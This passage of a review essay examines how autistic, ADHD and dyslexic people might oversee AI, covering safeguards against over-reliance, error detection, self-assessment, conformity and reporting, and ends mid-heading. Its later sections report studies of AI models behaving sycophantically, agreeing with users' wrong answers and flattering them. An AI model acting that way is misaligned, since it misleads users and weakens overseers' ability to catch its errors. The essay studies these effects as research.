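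Extra text is the clearest example of a safeguard that works better for some people than others. Suppose an AI adds a 150-word explanation to each answer. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 36 seconds to read it, and a dyslexic colleague who reads 125 words a minute needs 72. If each is willing to spend up to a minute checking for an error, the first will read the explanation and the second will skip it. The dyslexic colleague might then look careless in a log of their decisions, even though both would have behaved the same way if the explanation had been shorter or read aloud. Partial explanations might not solve the problem, because people would read less but have to reason more.

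A delay might stop someone with ADHD from clicking "accept" on impulse, or it might give them time to open another window and forget what they were checking. The 30-second wait in the experiment with meals would add six minutes to a set of 12 questions. Asking people to answer first also slows them down, but it gives them something to do. The two designs did not differ significantly on average in that experiment, but they could differ considerably for someone who finds it hard to wait.

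The best way to display an AI's confidence might depend on the user. An autistic user who prefers explicit language might find "70%" clearer than "moderately confident". Someone with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers that often occurs alongside dyslexia, might prefer the words. Showing both would be easy, but it would give everyone more to read.

De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that people may learn to respond to familiar prompts, such as warnings, without thinking, and that most studies of such safeguards last only one session. Studies that short can hardly detect the problem. Someone with ADHD might stop noticing a warning sooner than other people, or might benefit more from it because it brings wandering attention back to the task. An autistic person who is sensitive to noise might turn off an audible alarm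 and lose the safeguard entirely.

These are hypotheses, and testing them requires carefully chosen samples. In the opening example, where each person sees one wrong answer, researchers using a general sample would need about 880 people for an 80% chance of detecting that the delay affects the two groups differently. If they recruited equal numbers from each group, they would need about 320.

### Safeguards that adapt to the user

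If no single safeguard suits everyone, a system could choose one for each user based on the person's behavior or on information it has about them.

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested a system that responds to users' behaviour. Participants flew a simulated drone over a road and decided at each checkpoint whether to let the drone look for potholes automatically or inspect the image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% of the time in a storm. An on-screen gauge always showed its current reliability.

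People with only the gauge inspected 15% of the images themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm, which was not a significant increase. Other participants also received a warning if they kept choosing automatic inspection during the storm. A written warning, "This choice might not be a good idea", worked best. The people who saw it went from inspecting 17% of the images themselves to 63%. Their ability to tell roads with potholes from roads without them (d′) was 0.92 during the storm, compared with 0.38 for people without a warning. A symbol, a sound and a drone with cartoon eyes had smaller effects.

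The averages leave out 78 of the 194 people who started the experiment, because they steered the drone off course and ran out of time. Some of them may have struggled to fly and inspect at once, and the experiment cannot show whether the warnings would have helped them or distracted them further.

A system like this needs no diagnosis or questionnaire, but it has to estimate when a person would do better than the machine. Okamura and Yamada assumed that everyone could inspect images better than the drone during the storm, which was reasonable when the drone was right only half the time. The assumption is riskier when the machine and the person are closely matched. If a machine is right 80% of the time and the average person 85%, a warning against relying on the machine helps the average person but misleads someone who is right 70% of the time. Okamura and Yamada suggest estimating human ability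 from practice sessions, which would account for these differences if the system kept a separate estimate for each user.

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested a system that learned which kind of help to give, taking account of people's need for cognition. One version was designed to teach people about the task. It tended to give people low in need for cognition explanations without a recommendation, and they did learn more. But across participants, such explanations also led to more over-reliance than the other kinds of help. Learning and over-reliance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.008). Adapting a system to someone's thinking style can therefore help them learn without making them a better overseer.

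Adaptive systems also have to assess their users. De Jong argues that a system which assesses a professional's competence reduces that person's control over their own development. A system that adapted to ADHD or dyslexia would need sensitive health information, or would have to infer it from behaviour. The feedback notes that Maier and colleagues tested suggest a less intrusive approach. Their instructions allowed the AI writing the notes to mention that someone had asked for the full solution on four of the last five problems, but not to infer that the person gives up quickly.

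Designers could also test for problems before involving users. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) simulates an "ADHD-informed" user and recommends changes to an interface, which could help a designer notice that a warning disappears too quickly. But a simulation can only reproduce what its makers already believe about ADHD, so it cannot replace an experiment with people who have it.

Letting users choose their own safeguard would require neither a diagnosis nor guesswork. This may work well for formats, such as reading an explanation or listening to it, but it is riskier for safeguards that demand effort. In the experiment with meals, people were worst at catching the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted most. In the experiment with writing tasks, people thought more highly of the questions associated with the most over-reliance.

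## Do neurodivergent people notice and report errors differently?

Before an overseer can report an AI's mistake, she has to notice it and trust her judgement enough to act. She may then have to stick to that judgement when the AI or her colleagues disagree. Someone could be good at one of these steps and poor at another. Researchers have studied all of these steps in autistic people, though mostly without AI, and fewer of them in people with ADHD.

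### Finding a target in a cluttered picture

Results from visual search tasks support the idea that autistic people might catch more errors. In these tasks, people look for a target, such as an orange horizontal bar, among items that resemble it. In *Why is visual search superior in autism spectrum disorder?* (2009), 21 autistic children were faster overall than 21 non-autistic children of similar age and IQ. They searched just as efficiently when the items jumped to new positions twice a second, so they probably weren't relying on memory of where they had already looked. One theory is that autistic people tend to process details more than the whole picture.

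Gonzalez, Martin and colleagues (2013), in *Practice Makes Improvement*, tested whether this skill carries over to baggage screening. They showed 320 simulated X-ray images of luggage to 13 autistic men and 13 non-autistic men of similar age and IQ. Before each set of 40 bags, the men studied a picture of one dangerous item, such as a knife, which then appeared in half the bags. Each bag stayed on screen for up to four seconds.

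| | Autistic men | Non-autistic men |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous items found | 71% | 76% |
| Safe bags cleared, first half | 89% | 91% |
| Safe bags cleared, second half | 94% | 89% |
| Average time to find an item | 2.6 seconds | 2.1 seconds |

Overall, the groups did not differ significantly in how many dangerous items they found or how many safe bags they cleared, although the paper's subtitle describes the autistic adults as outperforming others. Only the autistic men got better at clearing safe bags with practice, but the gap between the groups in the second half fell just short of statistical significance (p = .08).

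The improvement may partly reflect a change of threshold. Someone who becomes readier to answer "no" will clear more safe bags but also miss more knives, and the two groups together found 79% of the items in the first half and only 68% in the second. The autistic men's sensitivity (d′) hardly changed between the halves, while the other men's fell. The autistic men may therefore have kept up their ability for longer, but they did not become better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. (The published d′ values are about twice what the percentages imply, so only the direction of change is informative.)

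A much larger study found no link between visual search and autistic traits. *Visual Search Performance Does Not Relate to Autistic Traits* (López Pérez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) tested 608 Swedish children aged 9 to 14, whose parents rated their autistic traits. The correlation between traits and search speed was 0.03. With a sample this large, the true correlation is unlikely to be above about 0.11, which would explain roughly 1% of the variation in speed. Traits did not predict accuracy either, and the 30 or so children with the highest scores were no faster than the rest. In *Autism Traits Predict Self-reported Executive Functioning Deficits in Everyday Life*, people with more autistic traits searched slightly more efficiently when there was no target, but this link was not statistically significant.

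These studies of traits do not rule out an advantage among diagnosed people, but the evidence there is mixed too. *Visual Search Performance in Children With ASD* followed autistic children from preschool age for three years. They performed about as well as other children at the start, but were faster and less accurate by the end. *The Impact of Perceptual Load and Distractors' Perceptual Grouping on Visual Search* calls the question unresolved and attributes some of the conflicting results to differences in task difficulty. Another possible reason, according to *Visual search in ADHD, ASD and ASD + ADHD*, is that earlier studies did not report whether their autistic participants also had ADHD or took stimulant medication.

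Even a real advantage might not help much with overseeing AI. The men screening luggage knew what they were looking for, but an overseer rarely knows in advance what an AI's error will look like. The Swedish children's task was closer to oversight in this respect, because they had to find whichever item differed from the rest. López Pérez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of this kind in which autistic children did marginally worse than others on the harder searches. Most search studies also use simple images and student participants, and *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* notes that their results may not extend to professional inspection.

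The kind of output also matters. Good visual search might help someone spot a wrong digit in a table or a lesion that an AI failed to mark on a scan, but it would not help with an invented legal case, which looks just like a real one.

### Staying alert

The fall from 79% to 68% in the baggage experiment happened within about half an hour and affected both groups. Real monitoring is often harder, because errors are rarer. Gonzalez and colleagues cite an experiment in which people searching for rare targets raised fewer false alarms but missed far more of the targets. As an AI becomes more reliable, its overseers may therefore become worse at catching the errors that remain.

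Long monitoring jobs might be especially hard for people with ADHD. In laboratory tests where people watch a stream of letters for an occasional target, those with ADHD miss more targets on average. *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (Shah, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which developers with ADHD reported difficulty sustaining attention and finishing tasks. The paper stresses that interruptions and frequent task switching contribute to these difficulties, so part of the problem lies in how employers organise the work.

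A person's attention may also depend on how much the job gives them to do. Baggage screeners make a decision every few seconds, while someone supervising an automated car may do nothing for an hour and then have to take over at once. A person with ADHD could do well at the first job and badly at the second, and an average score on a laboratory test would not reveal this.

Small differences in attention can matter a lot in such a job. If one driver is attentive 95% of the time and another 90%, and the car gives no warning before it fails, the second driver would be inattentive during twice as many failures. An alarm that reliably brought both drivers' attention back would remove most of the difference. An experiment on ADHD and automated driving would therefore need to test drivers both with and without the alarm.

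### Reviewing code

Code review, in which one programmer checks another's work before it goes into use, resembles human oversight of AI more closely than baggage screening does. The reviewer has to understand code she did not write and decide whether it is right. When an AI wrote the code, reviewing it is a form of oversight.

For *Investigating the Experience of Autistic Individuals in Software Engineering*, Sasportes, Liebel and Goulão (2025) interviewed 16 autistic people with programming and code review experience, five of them graduate students. Several described strengths that would help a reviewer, such as noticing patterns or small details that made no sense. One said he avoided errors "because I go into a lot of detail".

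Some of them also found it hard to follow the logic of other people's code, especially when it was abstract. Others found it hard to judge when their work was good enough to stop, or worried about offending colleagues with their feedback. Sasportes and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that close attention to detail can make a reviewer lose sight of the wider context. Such a reviewer might catch a misnamed variable in AI-written code but miss that the program solves the wrong problem.

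The researchers then surveyed 49 people, mostly recruited through software engineering groups. Autistic respondents did not differ significantly from the others in how they rated their attention to detail, problem-solving ability or comfort with AI tools. They reported more anxiety about badly formatted code and more trouble adapting to new software. If they do find new software harder to adapt to, an employer who keeps changing its review tools could make oversight harder for them.

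However, only five of the 49 respondents were autistic, so the survey could have missed any difference that wasn't very large. It also included more than 20 statements, so chance would probably produce about one statistically significant difference. Neither the interviews nor the survey measured how many bugs anyone found.

The evidence on developers with ADHD has a similar gap. Shah and colleagues built an AI assistant that breaks programming into stages, including a review stage where it helps the user check that the code works and write simple tests. They had trouble recruiting software engineers with ADHD, so they interviewed one who had tried the tool and surveyed experts who had watched a video of it. The feedback suggested that the assistant could help people start tasks and return to them after interruptions, but it did not show whether they reviewed code more accurately. If the assistant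 makes mistakes, the user also has to oversee it.

### Judging one's own competence

An overseer may reject good advice if she overrates her own knowledge, or accept bad advice if she underrates it. The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of people who are bad at something to overestimate how good they are at it. Hartman, Glassman and Hartman (2025), in *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees*, tested 53 autistic and 47 non-autistic adults, nearly all of them employed.

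Participants answered six questions from a cognitive reflection test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants then estimated how many questions they got right and what percentage of other people they outscored.

The autistic participants answered 3.4 questions correctly on average but estimated 4.15, overestimating their score by about 0.75. The non-autistic participants answered 2.7 correctly but estimated 4.49, overestimating by about 1.8. Roughly two-thirds of the difference in overestimation came from the autistic participants' higher scores, and a third from their lower estimates. But the difference remained when the researchers compared people within three score bands.

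Hartman and colleagues conclude that autistic employees are less susceptible to the Dunning–Kruger effect, but their analysis supports a narrower conclusion. Among both autistic and non-autistic participants, low scorers overestimated themselves much more than high scorers did, and this pattern was not significantly weaker in the autistic group (p = .78). The paper's figures imply that autistic low scorers overestimated themselves by about one question less than non-autistic low scorers. Autistic high scorers also gave lower estimates relative to their scores than non-autistic high scorers, by about half a question, and this made them less accurate because they were already underestimating themselves.

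This looks more like lower confidence in general than better self-knowledge. Lower confidence may help an overseer with poor judgment accept more of an AI's good advice, but it may also lead one with good judgment to let a wrong answer stand.

Participants also estimated only their total score. An overseer needs to know which of her judgements are doubtful, and someone who knows she got three out of six questions right may not know which three. Himmelreich's case for deferring to AI depends on how well people can identify their doubtful judgements, so the study does not show whether autistic people are an exception to it. Other research on how well autistic people monitor their own thinking has produced mixed results.

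The study's sample has weaknesses too. Participants reported their own diagnoses, and some of the non-autistic participants were relatives of autistic people or staff at the organisations that helped with recruitment. The researchers did not match the groups on cognitive ability.

Without matching, the study also cannot settle a related dispute about whether autistic people reason more deliberately. The autistic participants gave fewer tempting wrong answers (1.7 compared with 2.5) but not significantly more right ones. Hartman and colleagues cite three earlier papers in which autistic people gave fewer intuitive and more analytic answers, and two that found no link between autism and performance on the test, particularly after accounting for cognitive ability.

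If autistic people do reason more deliberately, they might be better at rejecting a plausible wrong answer from an AI. But the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball question comes from the person's own intuition, and anyone can check it with simple arithmetic, whereas an AI's wrong answer may come with a persuasive argument and be about something the overseer cannot check.

### Resisting faces, groups and computers

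People often judge whom to trust by features that reveal little about reliability. Hooper, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) tested whether autistic traits reduce this habit in *Should I trust you?*. They recruited 46 neurotypical men, average age 21, to play an investment game with computer-controlled partners. On each turn, a man received $10 in virtual money and chose how much to give his partner. The game quadrupled the gift, and the partner either returned half or kept everything. Two of the four partners had trustworthy-looking faces, but the partners' looks were unrelated to how they behaved.

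Before they had seen how any partner behaved, the men gave an average of $5.97 to trustworthy-looking partners and $3.33 to the others. The gap was smaller among men with more autistic traits, and these traits explained about 10% of the variation in the gap. These men rated faces for trustworthiness much as other people did, so they formed the usual impressions but acted on them less. Once the men had seen how partners behaved, autistic traits were not significantly linked to how much more they rewarded fair partners than unfair ones.

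A fluent style or a friendly cartoon face may also be a poor guide to whether an AI is right. Someone who ignored such cues and kept track of the AI's past errors would be a better overseer. But *Should I Trust You?* concerns photographs of human faces, and its participants were not autistic. Scores for attention to detail predicted the men's choices, while scores for social interaction did not, so people who pay close attention to detail might resist such cues whether or not they are autistic.

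Experiments on conformity are closer to the situation of an overseer who sees someone else's answer. In *Informational and Normative Influence on Conformity in Autism*, Kobayashi, Makino and colleagues (2026) distinguished going along with other people to be accepted from doing so to be right. They tested 30 autistic and 30 neurotypical adults in Japan, and the two groups were similar in age, sex and IQ.

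In one task, participants rated T-shirt designs, saw what other people had supposedly thought, and later rated the designs again. There was no correct rating, so the researchers took any shift towards the group's opinion as a sign of wanting acceptance. Autistic participants shifted as much as neurotypical participants, although the researchers had expected them to shift less.

In the other task, participants saw a cloud of dots for half a second and estimated how many there were. They were then shown a number described as the average of other people's estimates, which was always within 20 of the correct count, and could revise their own estimate, with a bonus for accuracy. The autistic participants revised their estimates significantly less, although the researchers had expected no difference between the groups on this task.

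This difference between the groups disappeared without nine of the 30 autistic participants, who never changed an estimate and were less accurate and earned less as a result. The researchers found this subgroup only after exploring the data, so another experiment needs to confirm it. Nobody knows why these nine people never revised their estimates.

The dot task is much like the dermatologists' experiment, so these nine people might also ignore an AI's advice, right or wrong. However, the participants believed the numbers came from people, and some might have treated a computer differently.

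*Social Conformity in Autism* (Lazzaro, Weidinger and colleagues, 2018) tested conformity to computers as well as to people. In the experiment, 22 autistic and 22 non-autistic adults tried to remember whether they had seen certain words before. They then saw answers supposedly given by either four other participants or four computer programs, which the researchers described as about as accurate as an average person. For 40 words in each condition, all four answers were wrong, although the participant had been right the first time.

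The autistic participants changed their answers to match the wrong ones as often as the non-autistic participants did. Both groups conformed more to people than to computers. This experiment is the closest of these to AI advice, and it doesn't support the idea that autistic people are harder to mislead. But with 22 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.85 standard deviations. Lazzaro and colleagues also excluded eight non-autistic participants, and no autistic ones, because they may have guessed that the answers were fake. If those eight had been harder to influence, excluding them would have made the non-autistic group look more conformist than it was.

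A chatbot cannot exclude anyone from a group, as colleagues can, so the wish for acceptance may matter less. But it can explain its answer and respond to objections, which the four simple programs could not. Whether someone goes along with a unanimous group is therefore weak evidence of whether they would go along with a chatbot.

### Saying that one would speak up

The bystander effect means that people are less likely to act on a problem when others are present. According to Shafai's *Organizational Benefits of Neurodiversity*, a summary of research published in 2023, the first study of this effect in autistic people surveyed 33 autistic and 34 non-autistic employees. Participants read about workplace problems such as inefficiency, unfair treatment and poor-quality work. The autistic employees said they were more likely to report the problems and less influenced by the presence of other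 people.

York University's *People with autism less likely to succumb to bystander effect* (2023) adds that when autistic employees would not act, they were more likely to name other people's influence as the reason. This might be useful to an organisation, because it can address a pressure that employees admit to. Shafai reports that autistic employees who did more to hide their autistic traits were more likely to say they would report a problem, but were also more influenced by others when deciding.

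Hartman and Hartman give more detail in a 2024 analysis of survey data from groups of the same size. Participants rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to act in four short scenarios, with between one and ten other people present. The autistic participants averaged 36 years old and the others 22 or 23, and more of the autistic participants were women. A 36-year-old employee may simply feel freer to complain than a 22-year-old. The researchers included age and sex in their statistical models as possible explanations, but comparing similar groups would be more convincing.

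The survey measured only what people said they would do. Answering "very likely" on a questionnaire risks nothing, while reporting a real problem can end a friendship or lead to the loss of a job, and people in general often fail to carry out their intentions. For example, if 80% of autistic employees and 60% of others said they would report an error, but only half of those autistic employees and two-thirds of those others did, 40% of each group would report it.

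It is hard to predict which group would follow through more. If autistic people answer questionnaires more frankly, their stated intentions may better predict what they do, and the real difference could be larger than in the survey. But some of the autistic programmers Sasportes and colleagues interviewed feared offending coworkers with their feedback, which could stop them from reporting a problem they meant to report. Hartman and Hartman also warn that organisations need to protect autistic whistleblowers from retaliation. A better test would place errors in an AI's output during ordinary work, then record who noticed them and who reported them.

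The bystander effect matters more to AI oversight when several people share responsibility than when one person privately corrects a chatbot's answer, with no colleagues to confront. When two checkers have to confirm a face match under the EU's AI Act, for example, each may relax because the other is also checking. A checker unaffected by the other's presence would be valuable, but the survey did not test whether autistic employees would behave that way with AI.

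### Choosing overseers by skill

Recruiting autistic people because of these average differences would be an unreliable way for an employer to choose overseers. In the study of self-assessment, the groups differed in overestimation by 0.54 standard deviations, a moderate difference by the standards of psychology. If both groups' scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen autistic person would overestimate themselves less than a randomly chosen non-autistic person only about 65% of the time.

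Employers could also use such generalisations to decide who gets the dullest work. *Toward an understanding of occupational burnout among employees with autism* suggests that repetitive and monotonous tasks may interest neurodiverse people but burden their neurotypical colleagues. This may be true of some autistic people, but many people with ADHD would find such tasks harder than most people do. An autistic employee who dislikes monotony could be assigned to watch an AI all day because her employer assumes that her diagnosis suits her to it.

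Testing the skill itself avoids this problem. *XRIndex* presents a short screening test for the ability to detect threats in X-ray images. The test grew out of a suggestion that people who naturally focus on visual detail may be good at the job, and the paper notes that in the general population this focus does not necessarily go with other autistic traits. An employer could likewise give every candidate a sample of an AI's work with some errors in it, and count both the errors they miss and the correct answers they reject. Candidates should have the same adjustments they would have in the job, such as software that reads text aloud or regular breaks. Otherwise a dyslexic candidate might fail for reading slowly when she would have caught the errors by listening.

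## Does an agreeable AI mislead some users more than others?

An overseer who has made a mistake is more likely to recheck her answer if the AI disagrees with her. Sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, removes some of those disagreements. Suppose a doctor gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and an AI that answers independently is right 80% of the time. The AI will disagree with her on 24 of her 30 mistakes. If it switches to her answer in half the cases where it would have disagreed, it will disagree on only 12.

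The sycophantic AI's agreement is also weaker evidence that the doctor is right. She is right 90% of the time when the independent AI agrees with her, but only 78% of the time when the sycophantic one does. She cannot tell from a single reply which kind of AI she has.

Sycophancy could also undermine the safeguard of having people answer before they see the AI's advice. If the doctor types her answer into the conversation, she gives the AI something to agree with. The interface would have to hide her answer from the AI.

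### Why holding firm may not help

Even if Hartman and Hartman's argument about autistic people's resistance to influence extends to AI, that resistance may not protect them from sycophancy, because a sycophantic AI supports what the user already thinks. When the user is wrong, resistance may also make the AI less useful for catching the mistake.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how much an AI model gives in to pressure by asking it factual questions and repeatedly challenging its answers. Its final answers were right 60% of the time with no special instructions, 82% when they told it to put accuracy before agreement, and 9% when they told it to agree. On general-knowledge questions without any challenge, all three versions scored between 53% and 54%, so the instructions changed how the model responded to pressure, not what it knew. An overseer who keeps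 insisting on a wrong answer may therefore get the AI to accept it, and then take the AI's agreement as confirmation.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) tested sycophancy in a task close to professional oversight. Novices used an AI to help find faults in machine-learning programs. The highly sycophantic version reinforced their misconceptions and led them to over-rely on it, and they performed poorly. Most said they had not noticed the sycophancy.

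One reason may be that sycophancy takes several forms, some easier to notice than others. LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, describes an experiment under way at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that separates numerical sycophancy, where the AI moves its answer closer to the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, where it flatters or reassures the user whether or not the answer is right. The researchers plan to adjust the AI's replies using both kinds to find out when, and for whom, sycophancy is helpful or harmful.

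Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. Obsequious chatbots made a worse impression and excited ones a better one, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. Readers may therefore dislike obvious flattery but not mind false agreement, which does more damage to oversight.

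If some autistic users ignore flattery or find it irritating, they may be less affected by it, but they would still get a wrong answer from an AI that changed its answer to match their mistaken one. An experiment that varied only the chatbot's tone could therefore make these users look better protected from sycophancy than they are.

### How sycophancy affects people in general

Cheng and colleagues' research, published in *Science* in March 2026, is the main evidence on how sycophancy affects people's judgement. They first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and reported that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. This seems to be a gap in percentage points. For general requests for advice, the counts in their earlier preprint give an average endorsement rate of 87% for the models, more than twice the 39% for people. These rates leave out answers that took no clear side,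 which made up more than half of each model's answers.

The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how this affects users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that said they were either right or wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or took the opposite view.

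Participants who received the sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.0 in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.4, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. Yet they rated the replies as better and trusted the adviser more. In the first and third experiments, they rated the AI's competence 6 to 8% higher and its integrity 6 to 9% higher.

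The second experiment also varied whether the researchers described the adviser as a person or an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its sycophancy affected their judgement just as much as the supposed person's did.

The researchers compared the sycophantic chatbot with one they had instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", rather than with a neutral one. The gap between the two groups therefore combines the effect of praise with the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that they avoided a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

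*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) covers five studies with 3,075 people and includes a neutral AI. In the longest study, 1,364 people had either 12 conversations with an AI over three weeks or none. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than those whose AI challenged them, but not significantly more so than those whose AI was neutral. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did.

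Some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may therefore come from the criticism that the other group received. Sycophancy could still harm oversight, because if criticism makes people reconsider, an AI that never criticises them leaves their mistakes in place.

The three-week study did find effects on relationships. People who used the sycophantic AI felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral AI. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with others.

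### People rate the more accurate assistant lower

Naveed and Fain also tested their versions of the model with real users. In one experiment, 200 people discussed three political topics, such as a four-day working week. They trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary model (3.7 versus 4.3 out of 5) and found it less respectful and less satisfying. The two versions instructed to be sycophantic scored no better than the ordinary model, perhaps because that model was already quite sycophantic.

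The ratings did not match the effects on people's opinions and work. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with every version, but the accuracy-first version made them less confident in 14% of discussions, compared with 4% for the ordinary model. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails using the AI's feedback, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

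Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as how readily it agreed, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. People who prefer direct feedback, as some autistic people do, might rate the less agreeable version more highly. If so, a company that followed the average preference for agreeable AI could remove the bluntness that served these users best.

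Users also tend to choose the agreeable version. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 55% preferred the sycophantic one to the neutral and challenging ones. Those who preferred it were more likely than others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose how much an AI challenges them is therefore unlikely to protect most of them.

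### Which traits changed the effect

Cheng and colleagues tested whether sycophancy affected some people more than others. The preprint's tables list attitude to AI, knowledge and use of AI, age, gender, ethnicity and the Big Five personality traits, but not neurotype. The table below adds the characteristics that Ibrahim and colleagues tested.

| Characteristic | Setting | Did it change the effect of sycophancy? |
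|---|---|---|
| Attitude to AI | Imagined disputes (Cheng and colleagues) | Yes, on feeling in the right |
| Attitude to AI | Real disputes (Cheng and colleagues) | Not detectably |
| Seeing the adviser as objective | Imagined disputes (Cheng and colleagues) | Yes, on feeling in the right and making amends |
| Age, gender, ethnicity, personality, use of AI | Imagined and real disputes (Cheng and colleagues) | Not detectably |
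| Strength of social network, agreeableness, earlier trust in AI advice | Three weeks of conversations (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Not detectably |

The results for attitude to AI and the other traits are corrected for the number of tests. The preprint's figures imply that the researchers tested 21 or 22 traits or categories against each of six outcomes. In the live chats, four results looked significant before correction, fewer than the six or so expected by chance alone.

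In the imagined disputes, the agreeable AI's effect on how much users felt they were in the right grew by about 0.3 points for each extra point on the scale of attitude to AI. This result remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but the same pattern was not significant in the live chats. The result may apply only to imagined situations or be due to chance.

Participants judged the adviser's objectivity just after reading its reply, so their judgments don't reflect a stable trait. People who liked being told they were right may have called the adviser objective for that reason. If seeing the adviser as objective does increase the effect, it could matter for some autistic users. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, the analysis of posts by people who identify as autistic, concludes that they valued ChatGPT partly because it seemed neutral and unable to judge them.

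### Why finding no difference does not show equal effects

Neither the preprint's trait tests nor those that Ibrahim and colleagues report can show whether sycophancy affects autistic people, or people with ADHD or dyslexia, more than others. Recording participants' neurotype would not have been enough, because each group would probably have been small.

Suppose 40 of the 800 people in the live chats had ADHD. Given the margin of error, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between these 40 and the others only if sycophancy's effect on feeling in the right differed by at least about 1.5 points. Correcting for 21 tests would raise that to about 2 points. Since the average effect was 1 point, sycophancy would have to raise the ADHD group's ratings by about 3. That is practically impossible unless the group had felt less in the right than others to begin with, because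 its average would otherwise be above 7, the top of the scale.

The preprint includes an example of this problem. About ten of the 804 participants in the first experiment were non-binary. The estimated effect of sycophancy on their willingness to make amends was 2.6 points more negative than for women, a gap larger than the average effect. The difference just missed significance after correction (q = 0.0505, against a threshold of 0.05). With about five non-binary people in each condition, this result could reflect a large difference that the experiment was too small to confirm, or a few unusual answers. The live chats, with another ten non-binary participants, showed no significant difference even before correction.

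The general traits are not good substitutes for a diagnosis either. Agreeableness, for instance, is how kind and cooperative someone is, which reveals little about whether they are autistic. Even if the effect were the same at every level of agreeableness, it could still differ greatly between autistic and non-autistic people.

### Loneliness and human-like machines

One reason to expect a difference is that autistic people are lonelier on average, and lonely people may look for company in non-human things. Researchers once expected autistic people to be less prone to anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities such as intentions and feelings to non-human things, on the theory that they have difficulty imagining other minds.

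Caruana, White and Remington (2021), in *Autistic traits and loneliness in autism*, found the opposite. They gave 281 autistic people and 484 people without a diagnosis a questionnaire. One item, for example, was about wondering whether a computer deliberately slows down after its owner shouts at it. On the questions about adult life, the autistic group averaged 26.8 out of 60 and the group without a diagnosis averaged 17.1, a difference of 0.63 standard deviations. The published totals for the whole questionnaire are smaller than the part scores they should include, so the adult scores are a safer guide. Another 105 people had other diagnoses, including ADHD, schizophrenia and anxiety, but the paper gives no separate result for ADHD.

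The researchers then asked 89 autistic adults about loneliness. Lonelier participants anthropomorphised more, but loneliness accounted for only about 6% of the variation. Caruana and colleagues suggest that autistic people have fewer opportunities for social connection, partly because non-autistic people are less willing to interact with them. But the correlation doesn't establish that loneliness causes anthropomorphism. They also suggest that treating objects as if they had intentions might make the world more predictable, which may appeal to people who find uncertainty hard to bear.

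Applying these results to sycophancy assumes that people who anthropomorphise objects will also become attached to chatbots, and that the attachment will make them easier to mislead. The study predates ChatGPT and tested neither assumption. A chatbot that answers in sentences is also quite different from a computer that seems to sulk, because many people treat the chatbot as human-like whether or not they anthropomorphise objects.

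Experiments on the general population give some reason to doubt the second assumption. Cheng and colleagues compared AI replies written in the style of a close friend with replies in a neutral, machine-like style, and the style did not change how much sycophancy affected people's judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that sycophancy had more effect on people with weaker social networks. But the first result concerns the AI's style, not the user's tendency to anthropomorphise, and neither study reports separate results for autistic people.

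### Autistic users who look for validation

The posts analysed in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* show why agreement might be especially welcome to some autistic people. Users described turning to ChatGPT when they were overwhelmed, without worrying about offending it or burdening their friends. Some felt that it processed information the way they did. This validation can be valuable to people whose accounts of themselves have often been dismissed.

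Other uses depend on ChatGPT disagreeing with the user when the user is wrong. One person used it to distinguish "reality from distortion" when they suspected someone of manipulating them. ChatGPT gets only one side of such a dispute, and Cheng and colleagues found that AI models often take the user's side even when most people would not. A sycophantic reply could therefore confirm the suspicion whether or not it was right, and an autistic person whom others have manipulated may have few other people to ask.

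Another user had ChatGPT write a questionnaire based on the official diagnostic criteria, and concluded "without a shadow of a doubt" that they were autistic. This person may well be autistic, but an AI that tends to agree would probably have encouraged the same conclusion in someone who was not, so its agreement adds little evidence.

Some users warned others about this problem. One wrote that ChatGPT "is coded to agree with you", and others advised against using it for diagnosis. The posts show both a desire for validation and an awareness of its dangers, but they don't show how common either is.

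### Delusions are a separate risk

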